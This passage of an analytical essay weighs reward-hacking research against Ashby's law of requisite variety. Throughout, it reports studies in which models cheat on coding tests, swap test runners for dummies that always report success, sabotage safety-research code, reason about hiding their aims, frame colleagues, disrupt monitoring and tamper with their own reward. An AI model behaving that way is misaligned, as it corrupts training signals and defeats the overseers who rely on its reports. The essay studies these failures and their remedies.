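MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks they knew were open to these cheats. When the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour rose sharply on all their misalignment tests, although training had never rewarded it for anything those tests measured. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

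### A reward from automatic tests

The reward in this experiment came from automatic tests, not a learned reward model. Human preferences for flattery or confident prose therefore had no effect on it, and no network had to guess the score of an unfamiliar answer. The tests were accurate whenever they ran properly, but they failed because the program could interfere with them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both learned rewards and automatic tests as compressing what people want into a simpler score, so that different behaviours end up with the same reward. That is close to a requisite variety argument, and it describes part of what happened, since a correct program and one that quits early both "pass". But the tests needed only two responses, pass and fail. They lacked information about which program was correct, because the cheating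 program had tampered with the source of that information.

One of the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained was GPT-OSS 120b, an open model from OpenAI. It could not overwrite its tests, but it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Ashby's table doesn't allow for this. The disturbance D can choose any row, but it cannot hide that choice from the regulator R or change the outcomes in the table.

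The difference also limits what we can infer from the experiment about learned rewards. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that it matters whether a model trains against automatic graders, which it can hack, or fuzzier ones, which it can only flatter or game. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) interprets this to mean that models treat people as fuzzier graders, and so misbehave towards them in subtler ways. If so, an error in a learned reward might affect a model's behaviour elsewhere differently from an error in a test suite.

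### Rewards that change what comes next

If R answers row 3 wrongly in the table game, it gets a *b* instead of an *a* in that round, and the next round starts with the same table and opponent. When a policy exploits a reward model's errors, those errors become more common, but they are still the reward model's errors. The Anthropic model, by contrast, changed its behaviour in situations that no test had scored.

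Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 are coding tasks, and its tests wrongly pass 20 bad programs. In Ashby's table, those are 20 bad outcomes. If learning to cheat also makes the model misbehave in 5% of the other 900 requests, there are 45 more bad outcomes. Those 45 did not come from wrong test results, because the tests were never run on those requests.

The entropy version of the law has the same gap. If the policy's outputs are the disturbances, the law still holds in every round, but it takes their entropy as given. In training, the reward for one output helps determine the policy's later outputs, whereas a thermostat does not affect the weather.

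Ashby's theorem allows R's moves to be as long as we like. Just as he counts a predator's whole attack as one disturbance, we could treat an entire scheme of rewards as one column and everything the trained model later does as the outcome. But to fill in the cells, the designer would need to know how each scheme affects the model's behavior everywhere, and counting the columns would not help with that. Those effects surprised the researchers.

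Ashby gives a better description earlier in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he discusses machines with inputs. Changing an input changes the rule by which such a machine moves from one state to the next, and training fits this description well. But the law of requisite variety is a theorem about the table, and it can't be used to predict which new rule a particular input will produce.

### Stopping the cheating

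MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. The most obvious was to prevent the cheating. If the model cannot cheat on the tests, training never rewards cheating, and there is no wider misbehaviour to remove.

That is hard to do thoroughly. In *Countdown-Code*, a test environment that separates passing the tests from getting the mathematics right, models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

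Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model had been writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them higher. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and its human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

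Requisite variety describes that backlog reasonably well. Reviewers can examine only so many environments in a week, just as a ship's telegraph can carry only so many orders in a minute. If faults that need separate attention arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, some will get through.

### More varied safety training

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. This eliminated misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out longer tasks with tools. Safety training on more diverse situations worked better.

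This is the study's best evidence for an interpretation based on requisite variety. With chat prompts alone, the developers could not respond to what the model did as an agent, but they could once they covered more kinds of situation. Langosco and colleagues got a similar benefit from moving the coin in CoinRun.

Dubiński and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of bad and harmless data, or on one after the other, and then asked it ordinary questions and questions that contained a cue from the bad data, such as a mention of fishing or an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

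| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| **20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes** | 0% | Up to 8.7% on the three questions reported |
| **20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat** | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| **90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat** | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| **Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats** | Near 0% | 0.41% |

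The harmless data helped, especially when it came last. But in the mixed datasets, it mostly taught the model in which situations to misbehave. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to ask for fishing trip activities, so this model would pass the usual tests. Developers who want to cover every situation still need a list of those situations, which they don't have.

Part of the list may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven. A model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

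### Permission to cheat

The remaining remedy was to change the prompt. During training, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that cheating was acceptable. The tasks stayed the same, and the model still cheated and was still rewarded for passing the tests, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has said it has started using it to train Claude.

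MacDiarmid and colleagues think giving the model permission to cheat works by breaking an association it acquired in pretraining. In human writing, people who cheat at their work tend to be dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may pick up those other traits too. A model that cheats with permission is only doing what it was told. Having a teacher ask for insecure code has much the same effect.

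Counting variety cannot explain this remedy. The permission changes neither the programs the model can write nor the score each program gets. A defender of the law might object that the permission adds one distinction, because it appears in every training prompt and is absent later. The model can then learn to cheat only where it sees the permission.

Some evidence supports that view. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt in later tests on other subjects, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. But some sentences work better than others, even though any fixed sentence would add the same single distinction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts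 that most strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training gave the best protection when used during training. The effect depends on what the sentence means to the model, which a count of distinctions doesn't measure.

A prompt can also trigger the trained behavior when it means the opposite of the training instruction. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that tends to make it claim to be Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never made the claim, while models trained without the instruction made it in 31% of answers. When given the instruction again, the models trained with it made the claim nearly every time. They also made it at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character, though this varied a lot between training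 runs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes inducing the unwanted trait during training with an add-on set of weights instead of a prompt, which is meant to leave fewer accidental triggers.

Anthropic's method may have been safer than these experiments suggest, because its model trained on its own outputs and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues included reasoning in the training data for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers under the original prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version without reasoning.

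### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders cannot rerun the Anthropic experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or the company's training environments. Golechha and colleagues used open models and public coding problems instead. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table shows the four runs in which a model learned to cheat after training on synthetic documents.

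| Run | Average over six misalignment tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 7B, first** | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| **Olmo 7B, second** | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| **Olmo 32B, first** | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| **Olmo 32B, second** | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the average. The evidence from Olmo 7B is also weaker because the comparison models, which had the same training with the cheats disabled, drifted towards misalignment too. For Olmo 32B, the synthetic documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Permission to cheat did not clearly help either, since some of the highest rates on the two tests in the table came from models trained with inoculation prompts.

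Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable coding tasks, without synthetic documents, and let the models find the cheats themselves. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On the six tests from the Anthropic study, their misbehaviour stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. The researchers tried to increase the misbehaviour by telling the models during training that cheating was evil, but this changed almost nothing.

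Both models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov think theirs learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. They also wonder whether the synthetic documents teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with malice, although Anthropic's model also misbehaved in the version without documents. A commenter on their post says several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished. If that is right, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

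The argument against the table does not depend on the effect being as broad as Anthropic first found. Yudelson and Ivanov's models still tried to cheat much more often in many environments that were not used in training. The rewards changed the models' behavior in situations that had never been scored, though the effect did not extend as far from the original tasks.

### Graded and ungraded situations

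A later Anthropic experiment suggests where the boundary might lie. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, it attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But when no grader was visible and misbehaving could not earn a high score, the trained model appeared aligned. The research nonprofit METR reached a related conclusion about real events. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

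Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with the insecure code experiments, where the misbehaviour turned up almost everywhere. It also reports a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that a model's reflexes, such as a clickbait style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while plans that take many steps do not. The evidence so far comes largely from his everyday use of the models, and nobody has a good explanation for why the effects of one kind of training spread so much further than those of another.

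If Qi and colleagues are right about their model, the usual way of applying Ashby's law, adding another scorer to an AI system that seems to have too little regulation, could backfire. For this model, a visible scorer set off the misbehaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic could get the model to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.
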